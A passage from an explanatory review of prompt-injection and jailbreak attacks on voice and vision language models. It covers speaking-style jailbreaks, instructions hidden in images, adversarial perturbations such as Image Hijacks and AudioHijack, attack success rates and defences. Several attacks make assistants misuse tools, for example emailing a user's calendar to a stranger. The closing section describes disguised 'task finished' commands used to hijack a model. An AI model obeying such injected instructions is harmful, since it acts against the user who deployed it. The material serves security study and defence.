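| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 56% | 85% |

On these requests, switching from text to the best speaking style raised the success rate most on GPT-4o. On another set of requests, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time as text, 47 per cent in a neutral voice and between 56 and 67 per cent in the five styles. Commanding and friendly voices both beat the neutral one, which is hard to explain with a theory that depends on one particular social signal. On Gemini, the written story alone accounted for most of the attack's success.

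Qwen2.5-Omni gave fewer harmful answers in speech, mostly because it stopped too early or repeated itself. Yu and colleagues found that only 13 per cent of its failures to give a harmful answer were refusals. Their figures for this model are uncertain, since the paper gives 56 per cent for the neutral voice in one place and 80 per cent in another.

In two smaller tests, requests in a plain voice got no more harmful answers than the same requests in text. With 20 requests recorded by people, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10 in text, 9 in a plain voice and 11 in a commanding voice. Gemini's counts, in the same order, were 12, 12 and 14. With 50 requests read by a different speech synthesiser, the counts were 23, 22 and 27 for GPT-4o and 38, 38 and 39 for Gemini. Differences of one or two requests could easily be chance.

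Speaking style had very little effect without the story. When Yu and colleagues read out harmful requests on their own, GPT-4o answered 1.0 per cent of those read in a neutral voice and 1.6 per cent of those read in an urgent one. Gemini answered 4.3 and 5.6 per cent.

Attacks that keep rewriting the request succeed much more often. Kang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o's voice interface by having a language model revise the wording after each failure and a synthetic voice read the result. This succeeded for 99.4 per cent of requests within 30 queries each, compared with 8.2 per cent for plain speech. They didn't send the same revised wording as text, so the result doesn't show that speech made the attack easier. The noises they had computed on SpeechGPT worked poorly against GPT-4o.

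Yu and colleagues repeated this method for 30 rounds on Gemini 2.0 Flash and reached a success rate of 89.6 per cent with an ordinary voice. Choosing the best speaking style in each round raised the rate to 98.3 per cent, the figure in their abstract. They say both versions had the same budget, but the second may have had more recordings to choose from because it tried several styles.

GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash both date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to the commercial voice models that have replaced them. Feng and colleagues tested newer open models, including two versions of MOSS-Audio from 2026. The larger version was no safer than the average of the ten models. Role-play succeeded against it 35 per cent of the time, and the best of 20 speaking styles succeeded 59 per cent of the time. The same attacks succeeded against the smaller version 9 and 12 per cent of the time,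 but it also refused 56 per cent of the harmless requests, more than any other model.

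## How can an image or a sound give instructions to a language model?

A vision-language or audio-language model receives the user's request and an image or recording from a third party as one sequence, with no reliable marker of which parts are instructions. Someone who controls the image or recording can therefore affect what the model does as well as what it describes.

### Orders and data in one sequence

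Models that take only text have the same weakness. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that keeps instructions and data apart, and measures the problem with 9,160 pairs, each containing an instruction and a text to apply it to. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to either the original instruction or the text. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second.

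*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares the numbers that Llama 3.1 8B, an open text model from Meta, computes internally for a set of 300 instruction texts and a set of 300 user texts. The distance between the two sets, where zero means that they look alike, was about 0.61 at the input, rose to 0.91 a quarter of the way through the model, and then fell steadily towards the output. The paper concludes that the model partly separates instructions from other text but loses that separation before the layers that determine its answer. Some of the distance may reflect differences in subject and style between the two sets.

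Injected instructions are harder to notice in pictures and sounds than in text. A user can spot a suspicious sentence in an email, but can't tell how an encoder will process a slightly altered photograph. The model doesn't need internet access either, because an attacker can email someone a picture or an audio clip and rely on them to upload it (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023, *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*).

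An attacker can write the instruction into the image as text, or compute a perturbation that makes the model output a chosen sentence. The attacker can also alter an input so that its embedding is close to that of something else, or split a request between image and text so that neither part looks harmful.

### Text that the model can read

An attacker can put written instructions in an image without access to the model's parameters, but the attack works only if the model reads the words and treats them as an instruction. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two open research models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, and it failed. In the same year, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) found in *Jailbreak in pieces* that two commercial chatbots, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, read and followed instructions inside images. Bing often ended the conversation when the researchers typed the same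 instruction into the chat.

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works when the attacker also tries to hide the text. They tested GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, on everyday photographs with added instructions. An attack succeeded if the model wrote the attacker's chosen output instead of describing the photograph.

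| Appearance of the text | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Bright purple, 12 different wordings | 73–100%, depending on the wording |
| One colour, slightly lighter than the surrounding area, with an added order to ignore the objects in the photo | 64% |
| The same colour without the added order | 41% |
| Each letter coloured to match the patch behind it | 25% |
| Each pixel of the text blended with the pixel behind it | 10% |

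The better the text blended in, the less often the model followed it. When the text was exactly the average colour of the area, the model followed it 18 per cent of the time, down from 64 per cent. Larger text also worked more often. In a separate test with purple text, the smallest lettering worked in none of 800 queries, while lettering three times as large worked in 303.

The picture was the only input in these tests, so the hidden text had no user request to override. The attack might work less well when a user asks a specific question. Nagaraja and colleagues report no test of whether people could see the text. The version that reached 64 per cent puts a block of lettering in a single colour on a plain surface, where an attentive viewer might notice it.

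### A perturbation that makes the model write a chosen sentence

With white-box access, an attacker can do without readable words. Bagdasaryan and colleagues look for a perturbation δ that makes the attacker's sentence y the most likely reply:

minimise over δ: loss( model( Emb(question), Enc(x + δ) ), y )

Here x is the original picture or host recording, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. The software works through y one token at a time, supplying the earlier tokens as if the model had already written them. If y has three tokens and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, then y has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so they calculate the loss using likely questions.

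A single sentence from a chatbot can send a user to a fraudulent website. To control the rest of the conversation, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a method they call dialog poisoning. A chatbot receives the earlier exchanges again with every new question. If the altered picture makes it begin by declaring that it will always follow a certain instruction, that declaration becomes part of the input for every later reply. The perturbation only has to work once, because the model's ordinary tendency to follow instructions then leads it to keep following the one it declared.

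An altered picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate. Altered sounds made PandaGPT mention Italy in one case and write a phishing message in another. During the attacks, the models could still answer questions about what the picture or sound contained, which makes the attack less obvious than one that makes the reply unusable.

These attacks were proofs of concept. The researchers had full access to both models, used one fixed opening request for pictures and one for sounds, and put no limit on the size of the perturbation. They give examples but no success rates. The user would see the instruction in the chatbot's first reply.

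Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, made pictures that work with many different requests. Their objective adds up the loss over a large set C of user requests:

minimise over x: sum over q in C of loss( model(x, q), B(q) )

B(q) is the reply the attacker wants for request q. It can be the same sentence every time or depend on the request, as when the attacker wants the model to copy the user's words into an email. For both attacks, the researchers drew C from a collection of 52,000 ordinary instructions and tested the finished pictures on 1,000 others.

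The attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA used different limits on how far any colour value in the picture could change. These values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each one change by about 3 per cent of the full range.

| Limit | Writes a fixed sentence | Copies the user's text into an email command | Answers a forbidden request | Answers as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome |
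|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

The fixed sentence had to match exactly, and a program had to be able to run the email command. But the assistant was hypothetical, so no email was sent. With an unaltered picture, the model answered 4 per cent of the forbidden requests.

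The Eiffel Tower attack is harder because no single sentence captures the behaviour. Bailey and colleagues first gave the model a written instruction to believe the false claim and recorded the probability it gave each possible next token. They then looked for a picture that produced the same probabilities without the instruction. The best picture led the model to say that the tower stood by the Tiber, a detail that wasn't in the instruction. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of over 80 per cent for all four attacks and describes the perturbations as small, but for the false claim, only a picture that could be changed without limit reached that rate. The test had 20 questions, so 85 per cent is 17 questions and 5 per cent is one.

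Pictures gave the attacker more control than text did. With 32 computed nonsense tokens in place of the picture, the success rate was 13.5 per cent for the fixed sentence and zero for the email command, but 82 per cent for forbidden requests. An attacker can nudge a pixel in the direction of the gradient, but can only change a token by replacing it with another.

An attacker may control only part of the picture, such as an advertisement in the corner of a web page that an assistant is viewing. A square in a fixed position covering 7 per cent of the picture produced the chosen sentence 95 per cent of the time, but the email command only 4 per cent of the time. When the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the picture to be reliable.

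None of the pictures worked on a model they were not made for. Pictures made on LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, another open model, or vice versa. A picture computed on LLaVA and a third model together worked 99.8 per cent of the time on LLaVA and 80.6 per cent on the third model, but never on BLIP-2. An attacker who wants to use this method against a closed commercial model first has to make the pictures work on models they were not made for. AudioHijack, the 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues, applies the same approach to current audio-language models.

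### Moving an embedding close to something else

Instead of calculating what the model will write, an attacker can target the encoder. The aim is to make a picture of one thing produce nearly the same embedding as something else, perhaps a sentence. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, use this objective:

minimise over δ: 1 − cos( Enc₁(x + δ), Enc₂(y) )

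Enc₁ encodes the attacker's picture or sound, and Enc₂ encodes the target y, which can be text. The cosine of two embeddings, which are lists of numbers, is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The attack suits encoders such as Meta's ImageBind, which are trained to give similar embeddings to matching pictures, sounds and texts.

In ImageBind, the average cosine between a photograph and its correct label was only 0.29. With a limit of 16/255, the attack raised the cosine between a photograph and a randomly chosen wrong label to 0.96. A program that labels each picture by finding the nearest text then chose the wrong label for all 100 test pictures. The attack also worked on sounds, which ImageBind represents as spectrograms, grids of how loud each frequency is at each moment. The attack altered the values in these grids, and at the three loosest of the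 five limits tested, all 100 test sounds received the attacker's label.

The attacker doesn't need to know which program will use the embedding. When the researchers fed embeddings of altered photographs to an image generator, 64 per cent of the pictures it produced matched the attacker's label. They also attacked Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon. They started with pictures altered using open encoders and refined them by querying Titan repeatedly. The attack succeeded on 42 per cent of 50 examples and cost about a dollar per picture.

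Compressing the pictures as JPEGs cut the attack's success rate on ImageBind from 100 to 5 per cent, but it rose back to 88 per cent when the attackers included compression in their calculation. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, report attack success rates near zero on ImageBind when a generative model redraws the input several times and the system combines the results. Like JPEG compression, this defence may work less well against an attacker who plans for it.

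These attacks make a system misidentify what a picture shows, which can do harm but doesn't give the system an instruction. To give an instruction this way, an attacker would have to make the picture's embedding similar enough to that of a written command for the language model to follow the command.

### Why a picture rarely passes for a sentence

The main obstacle is the modality gap, a term from *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). LLaVA uses the image encoder from CLIP, OpenAI's pair of image and text encoders. *Mind the Gap* found that all of CLIP's image embeddings lie in one region and all its text embeddings in another, so a photograph of a dog is closer to other photographs than to the word "dog".

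This can happen because CLIP is trained to make each picture more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, which doesn't require the picture and caption to be close. In ImageBind's figures, photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 with the right label and 0.09 with a random one, which is enough to tell the two labels apart.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues argue that two encoders place their outputs in separate narrow cones even before training, and that training by comparison keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap still appeared in a simulation without the separate cones or other suspected causes, and attributes it to the training method itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further explanations, including too little training and captions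 that omit much of the picture. It also notes that pushing the two regions together afterwards can make the model perform worse. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as common in encoders of this kind.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to match a picture's embedding to that of a written instruction and failed. Matching is even harder in their models than in CLIP, because the language model's word embeddings and the image encoder come from separate systems that weren't trained to align. There is also little room for an instruction, because ImageBind condenses a whole picture or sound into one list of numbers, the size that PandaGPT's language model uses for a single token. And a picture that did match the instruction would lose its own content, so the model could no longer discuss it with the user. Bailey and colleagues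 also failed to match embeddings in informal tests, so they targeted the model's replies instead.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues reached a cosine similarity of 0.96 with text because a perturbation can push a picture's embedding across the gap between image and text embeddings. That is enough to mislead a program that only picks the nearest label, but a language model has learned to interpret the embeddings of real pictures and may not be able to interpret one that lies among the texts. The attack does sometimes work on language models. After the researchers matched thermal images to a text about an armed criminal, PandaGPT described something unsafe in about two thirds of cases.

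### A request in two harmless halves

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh got around the gap by matching pictures to other pictures. In their jailbreak, the user types a vague question, such as how to make the things shown, and attaches an innocent-looking picture whose embedding is nearly the same as that of a photograph of something forbidden. Neither a filter checking the text nor a person checking the picture finds anything harmful, but the language model combines the text and picture and answers the full question.

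The calculation minimises the distance between the two embeddings:

minimise over x: | Enc(target) − Enc(x) |²

To prepare the attack, the attacker needs only the image encoder, which is often a public model such as CLIP, and not the language model. This takes 10 to 15 minutes on a modest graphics card. The attacker can then reuse the same picture with different questions, or the same question with different pictures, instead of starting again for each request.

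The researchers compared four kinds of target on two open models. They used eight categories of forbidden content and asked every question 25 times, with three people judging the answers:

| What the picture's embedding matched | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful words, through CLIP's text encoder | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| A picture of the harmful words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| A picture of the harmful object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
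| A picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

These results are the clearest evidence of how the modality gap affects an attack. Matching an image to the words as text almost never worked, but matching it to a picture of the same words worked most of the time. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that matching the text directly gives the image an embedding unlike that of any real image. They attribute the lower success rates on LLaMA-Adapter V2 to its poorer understanding of images, so a better model of the same design might be easier to attack.

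They also tested the method with a stranger supplying the picture and the user asking for something ordinary, such as a cover letter or a message about groceries. Hidden content from the picture appeared in 75 to 81 per cent of LLaVA's replies and 36 to 42 per cent of LLaMA-Adapter V2's. Hiding a written order in the picture was less effective. The models sometimes followed the order, but the researchers say the probability was low.

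### Changing the question the user seems to have asked

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack meant to change how the model understands the user's text without altering that text. The paper defines cross-modal prompt injection as a change to the image alone that makes the model carry out a different task from the one in the text, where the attacker chooses both the new task and the answer. In the attacks it calls multimodal, the task changes only if the attacker also alters the text.

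Their method, CrossMPI, targets the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the language model computes as it combines picture and text. The attacker chooses a question q′ and a picture x′, gives them to an open model and records its hidden states. The calculation then looks for a perturbation of the victim's picture x that produces similar hidden states while the user's question q stays the same:

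minimise over δ: loss(answer) + α · sum over chosen layers of | H(q, x + δ) − H(q′, x′) |² + β · fine detail in δ

H stands for the hidden states of one layer. The first term makes the attacker's answer more likely, as in the earlier attacks. The last term discourages fine-grained noise, which is easier to see and tends to work only on the model it was computed for. The limit on pixel changes averages 16/255 and is higher near the main object than elsewhere.

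The team computed perturbations on open models and tested them on six others or on different versions of the same one. For each target, these are the results with whichever source model worked best:

| Target model | Everyday scenes (MSCOCO) | Single objects (ImageNet) | Pictures with text (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 with Llama 2 | 28% | 27% | 53% |
| MiniGPT4 with Vicuna | 90% | 70% | 52% |
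| InstructBLIP | 91% | 94% | 82% |
| BLIP-2 | 96% | 93% | 81% |
| BLIVA | 91% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13% | 29% | 21% |

The average across the six models is 66.4 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL, the newest, averages 21 per cent, and the other five average 75. The 21 per cent depended on using Qwen2.5-VL's predecessor, Qwen2-VL, as the source. On the pictures with text, perturbations from the other three source models worked on Qwen2.5-VL only 9 to 11 per cent of the time. Choosing the best source for each target inflates the results, because an attacker who couldn't test on the target wouldn't know which source to use. The team tested no closed models.

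CrossMPI assumes that the attacker knows the user's exact question, but someone who sends a picture to a stranger usually doesn't. Bailey and colleagues' pictures fit that situation better, because they worked with questions that hadn't been used to make them.

The test was narrow because the attacker's task was always to name the animal or object in the picture, and the intended answer was a sheep, a cat or a phone. If a model answers "a sheep" to a question about something else, the attack may have changed how the model interprets the question, but it may also have made the model recognise a sheep in the picture. An older attack that only makes the picture resemble the target succeeded 41 per cent of the time on average in the same test, and it beat CrossMPI by 56 per cent to 29 on Qwen2.5-VL with the ImageNet pictures. So a good part of CrossMPI's success could come from changing how the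 model interprets the picture. A task such as translating the user's question or sending a message would better separate the two explanations.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues also wrote visible instructions into the images. These succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time on average, even though the user's request mentioned the text in the image. The models differ from GPT-4-turbo, which may partly explain the gap between 1.6 and 64 per cent, but the gap is also consistent with the suspicion that readable text succeeds much more often when no user has asked for anything.

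Yang and colleagues credit much of the attack's success to targeting the middle layers, where the model combines the question with the picture. Their own comparison gives little support for this. On the four models not used as the source, targeting the middle layers beat targeting the early ones by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points and the final ones by 0.5 to 2.9. They report drawing 500 pictures from each collection, but most of their percentages fit a total of 102 or 103, in which case a one-point lead is a single picture.

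## Can a recording make a voice assistant act against its user?

A recording can make a voice assistant search the web, download a file or email the user's calendar to a stranger when the user asked only for a summary. The most detailed evidence comes from AudioHijack, an attack Chen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. In tests that supplied the recording as a file, it worked on open models and on commercial versions of some of them. In July 2026, another group showed that a disguised command mixed with the user's speech could also misdirect closed models from Google and OpenAI.

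### Putting the order into the assistant's reply

The AudioHijack attacker is a stranger who sends a recording and needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. Chen and colleagues describe several ways the recording could reach an assistant. A user may upload a voice message or video that contains it, or someone in an online meeting may send the sound to an assistant that is listening in. An agent such as OpenClaw, which people run themselves and connect to WhatsApp or Slack, may fetch the file on its own, in which case perhaps nobody listens to it.

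The attacker could mix a spoken command into the recording, but the user might hear it, and some audio-language models don't follow spoken instructions. Giving the sound the same embedding as a written command is difficult because of the modality gap, the separation between a model's audio and text embeddings. AudioHijack therefore alters the recording so that the model's reply begins with words the attacker chose, an approach Bagdasaryan and colleagues had used earlier.

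Because the model continues from what it has already written, a reply that starts by agreeing to email the calendar is likely to continue with the command to do so. Assistants send email through tools. The model writes a command in a fixed format, and the software around it runs the command. That software cannot distinguish a command that originated with the user from one that originated with the recording. The user may notice the odd reply, but perhaps only after the email has been sent.

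### Calculating the perturbation

In models with a codebook, Chen and colleagues smooth the abrupt switch between entries by giving every entry a weight:

weight of entry k = exp((−dₖ + gₖ) / τ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all entries

dₖ is the distance between the encoder's output and entry k, gₖ is a new random number drawn each time, and τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose there are three entries at distances of 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0. With τ set to 1 and the random numbers left out, their weights are 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. If a small change in the sound brings the second entry to a distance of 1.1, the first entry is still the nearest, so the model would behave as before. But the second entry's weight rises to 0.44, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. The software uses the weights only to calculate the gradient. When it runs the model to check its output,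 it picks a single entry, as the real model does.

The recording also has to work with requests the attacker has never seen. Chen and colleagues average the loss over 100 sample requests, which is expectation over transformation with requests in place of rooms. They also noticed that when a recording failed with a new request, the model's attention had shifted from the recording to the request. So they added a penalty for too little attention to the recording:

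minimise: average over requests q of loss(model(x̂, q), y) + distance of x̂ from the echoing original + 50 · max(0.015 − W, 0)

x̂ is the altered recording and y is the reply the attacker wants. W is the share of attention that the tokens of that reply give to the recording, averaged over all parts of the model that compute attention. If W is 0.010, the last term adds 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 to the total. Once W reaches 0.015, the term disappears and the calculation can concentrate on the other two.

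The middle term is there to hide the perturbation, which AudioHijack makes by changing the host recording's echoes rather than adding a quiet sound. The attack cuts the recording into frames of about 0.2 seconds and gives each frame its own short set of echoes, starting from the measured impulse response of a real room. It then adjusts the strength of these echoes, smooths the joins between frames and restores the original loudness. The middle term keeps the result close to how the recording would sound in the real room. Echoes therefore help hide this attack, although they hinder attacks that have to work over the air.

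### Thirteen open models

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models with two to nine billion parameters. Three represent audio as discrete tokens, nine as continuous features, and Kimi-Audio as both. The researchers tried to make the models misbehave in six ways: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, stating a falsehood (such as that the Earth is flat), passing on a fraudulent link, adopting a persona and misusing tools.

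For the first five kinds of misbehaviour, they chose ten target replies and computed one 15-second recording for each reply on each model. They tried every recording once with each of 100 new requests, typed or spoken. The target text appeared in 89 to 95 per cent of replies, depending on the kind of misbehaviour, and the misbehaviour occurred in 84 to 94 per cent. These averages come from 13,000 tries but only 130 recordings, so one unusually suitable or unsuitable host recording could affect 100 results.

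The attack was much less successful on SpeechGPT, where it produced the misbehaviour in only 15 to 42 per cent of tries. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SpeechGPT's small codebook, which gives the attacker fewer sounds to choose from. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which have far larger codebooks, were about as vulnerable as the models with continuous features. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes wrote the false claim and then corrected it.

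Only three of the models could use tools, and the researchers gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email. In some tests, the attack aimed to make the model output the complete tool command in the format the software reads. In others, it aimed for an ordinary sentence agreeing to the action, which left the model to write the command.

| Unauthorised action | Target reply | Ultravox v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini |
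|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Command | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Search the web | Sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | Command | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Download a file | Sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | Sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The paper's headline range of 79 to 96 per cent comes from averaging the results in this table over the three models. The calendar theft succeeded 79 per cent of the time, and the web search succeeded 96 per cent of the time when the command was the target. The calendar attack can't use a ready-made command for the email, because the attacker doesn't know what the calendar contains. Most of the attack's failures on Voxtral Mini came from the model asking the user to confirm before it sent the email. These requests protected the calendar more than any other difference between the models.

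Targets in command format generally worked better, and Chen and colleagues conclude from this that developers have trained these models too heavily to produce structured output. Another, simpler reason may be that the model has fewer details to get wrong when the sound specifies the whole command.

### How much preparation the attack needs

An ablation study on Voxtral Mini removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. Recordings computed for a single pair of requests, one typed and one spoken, produced the misbehaviour with new requests 18 to 65 per cent of the time. Recordings computed on many requests did so more than 77 per cent of the time for every kind of misbehaviour. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points to the single-pair version but 1 to 14 points to the version computed on many requests, so most of the benefit comes from the variety of requests. Attention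 to the recording also rose during the calculation without the penalty, so the penalty seems to speed up an increase that happens anyway.

With 50 sample requests instead of 100, the attack's success rate on Voxtral Mini stayed above 85 per cent, and with 20 it stayed above 64 per cent. Shortening the host recording weakens the attack more, because it leaves less sound to alter. At 10 seconds the success rate was at least 75 per cent, and at 7.5 seconds it was at least 63 per cent. Making the model choose its words more randomly also weakens the attack, particularly when the goal is to make the model use a tool, because one wrong character can spoil a command.

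A podcast or a meeting lasts much longer than 15 seconds, and the rest of the recording draws the model's attention away from the altered part. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of longer clips to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model in the study, reply that it could hear nothing. This worked 97 per cent of the time in a one-minute clip and 58 per cent in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89 per cent. Computing the alteration on two data-centre graphics cards took 32 minutes for the one-minute clip and 107 minutes for the ten-minute clip. The half hour that Chen mentioned in an interview, and that many news reports repeated, is therefore about right for a short clip and a small model.

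### The commercial versions

Chen and colleagues also attacked three commercial models through the interfaces that Microsoft and Mistral offer to developers. Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini have open versions, on which the researchers computed the recordings. For Voxtral Small, they reused recordings made for Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a language model about an eighth of the size. All the tries had already succeeded on an open model, 50 for each misbehaviour:

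| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a fraudulent link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

We can estimate how much selecting only successful tries inflates these figures. The five tool attacks on the open Voxtral Mini succeeded 86 per cent of the time on average. If 65 per cent of those successes carry over to the commercial version, an untested recording would work there at least 56 per cent of the time, since some recordings that fail on the open version may also work on the commercial one. The correction is too small to reassure a company that publishes a model and sells nearly the same one.

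Voxtral Small is the better test of what an attacker can do with access only to a related model. The attack still made Voxtral Small misuse a tool in 41 per cent of the selected tries, but it rarely made the model reproduce a fraudulent link, which requires every character of the address to be right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings don't yet transfer well between model families, and they did not attack the voice modes of ChatGPT or Gemini.

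To test what the paper calls "agents", the researchers supplied the definitions of the four tools themselves, as a developer would when building an assistant. The commercial models wrote the unauthorised commands, but the tests don't show what a finished assistant would have done with them, since it might ask for confirmation or forbid emails to unknown addresses.

Chen and colleagues reported the weakness to Microsoft and Mistral. The technology news site Futurism quotes Microsoft's reply from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft thanked the researchers and pointed out that they had used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that developers usually build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further protection. Mistral did not respond to the magazine.

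Microsoft is right about the scope of the tests, and the paper lists the same limitation. But in its reply, Microsoft does not dispute that the model can be hijacked, and it leaves protection to application developers. A developer who connects the model to a mailbox without adding a confirmation step would recreate the setup that Chen and colleagues tested.

### Would the user hear it, and would it work on a smart speaker?

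Chen and colleagues fed every recording to the models as a file and left tests on phones and smart speakers to future work. Futurism's report, however, opens with a scenario in which a YouTube video playing in the background hijacks a smart speaker and gives criminals access to photos and bank accounts. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, also mentions smart speakers.

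The difference matters because, as Sadasivan and colleagues found, playback can destroy a perturbation that was not designed to survive it. AudioHijack adds artificial echoes to make the recording sound natural, but does not prepare it for the echoes of the victim's room. In one defence test, however, resampling and filtering the recordings did little to expose them, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the perturbation surviving such processing. They did not report how often the attack still worked afterwards, or test recordings sent through a messaging app or video call, where compression might damage the perturbation.

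AudioHijack changes the echoes of ordinary speech and music at pitches people can hear, but press reports also describe the sound as inaudible. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją*, the human ear can't register the malicious frequencies, which would be a fair description of an ultrasonic attack. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* is more careful in its text, which calls the changes nearly imperceptible.

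Chen and colleagues used computed measures and did not test listeners, so even "nearly imperceptible" overstates the evidence. In speech, AudioHijack's perturbation had about 0.12 per cent of the recording's power, compared with 0.6 per cent for the better of two methods that add noise. On PESQ, a measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, AudioHijack's recordings scored 3.16 and the noisy ones 2.23. Music hid the perturbation a little better than speech did.

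These comparisons favour AudioHijack. The researchers measured its recordings against an echoing version of the original, so the added echo doesn't count as a change, but they measured the rival recordings against the original itself. This is arguably reasonable, since the victim never hears the original and many voice messages are recorded in echoing rooms. However, a room's echoes stay much the same throughout a recording if nobody moves, while AudioHijack's change five times a second. Only a listening test could show whether people notice, as Schönherr and colleagues' listeners usually did.

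The paper does not support two other claims in the press. Rzeczpospolita reports that the attacks transfer easily to closed commercial systems, but the only commercial models tested were closely related to open ones, and success rates on Voxtral Small were as low as 14 per cent. Piacente (2026), in *Los sistemas de voz de IA son vulnerables a ataques de audio*, writes that criminals use these sounds to make models carry out unauthorised actions, but the paper describes only laboratory experiments with placeholder web and email addresses.

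### Warnings, self-checks and a look at the model's attention

Chen and colleagues tried several defences. The simplest was a warning in the developer's instructions that explained the attack and gave the model one example of a normal exchange and one of a hijacked exchange. On Voxtral Mini, the warning lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour, and by more for the other two, refusals and fraudulent links. The recordings had been computed without the warning, so an attacker who expected it could include it in the calculation, and it might then lower the success rate even less.

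The second defence prompted the model to compare its reply with the user's request and report any sign of an injected command. It caught 28 per cent of the hijacked replies and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the normal ones. It almost never caught hijacked replies that politely refused the request or falsely claimed the recording was empty, since an assistant that had not been hijacked might give either answer.

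Other detectors test how easily the model's answer changes. One hides some of the audio tokens and measures how far the model's predictions shift. Given one altered and one clean recording, it ranked the altered one as more suspicious 71 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on how much it hid, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When set to miss altered recordings and flag clean ones at the same rate, it misjudged 21 to 36 per cent of recordings. WaveGuard, which was designed for speech recognisers, distorts the sound instead. An adapted version did little better than chance here.

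AudioHijack draws the model's attention to the recording, and the most successful detector relied on this shift. In every part of the model that computes attention, the researchers measured how much the reply's tokens attended to the recording and how much to the user's request, then trained a simple classifier on the differences. It caught 93 per cent of the attacks, and 98 per cent of the recordings it flagged were attacks.

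They then tried an adaptive attack, lowering the floor on attention from 0.015 to 0.01 so that the recording would stand out less. The detector caught only 69 per cent of these attacks, and 90 per cent of its alarms were correct. The change lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. This was a mild test, because the attacker changed only one setting. Someone with a copy of the detector could use its output to search for a recording that fools both the model and the detector.

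Even the better figures could mean many false alarms in ordinary use. If the test used equal numbers of altered and clean recordings, the detector flagged about 1.9 per cent of clean recordings before the adaptive attack and 7.7 per cent after it. At those rates, a service that received one malicious recording for every thousand clean ones would have about 19 false alarms per malicious recording before the adaptive attack and 77 after it. The detector also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the company that runs the model could use it, but a developer who only rents access could not.

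### A second voice while the user is speaking

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes concurrent injection, an attack in which someone nearby plays a disguised command while the user is talking to an assistant. The attacker has no access to the model's parameters or internal workings, can't read the developer's instructions or control what the user says, and doesn't need precise timing. They make the command hard for people to notice or understand and boost it enough for the model to pick it out, rather than computing a perturbation. Each command begins with a short phrase that imitates a change of task. Announcing that the previous task was finished worked best, succeeding 61 per cent of the time, while imitating the end of the model's own reasoning succeeded only 20 per cent of the time.

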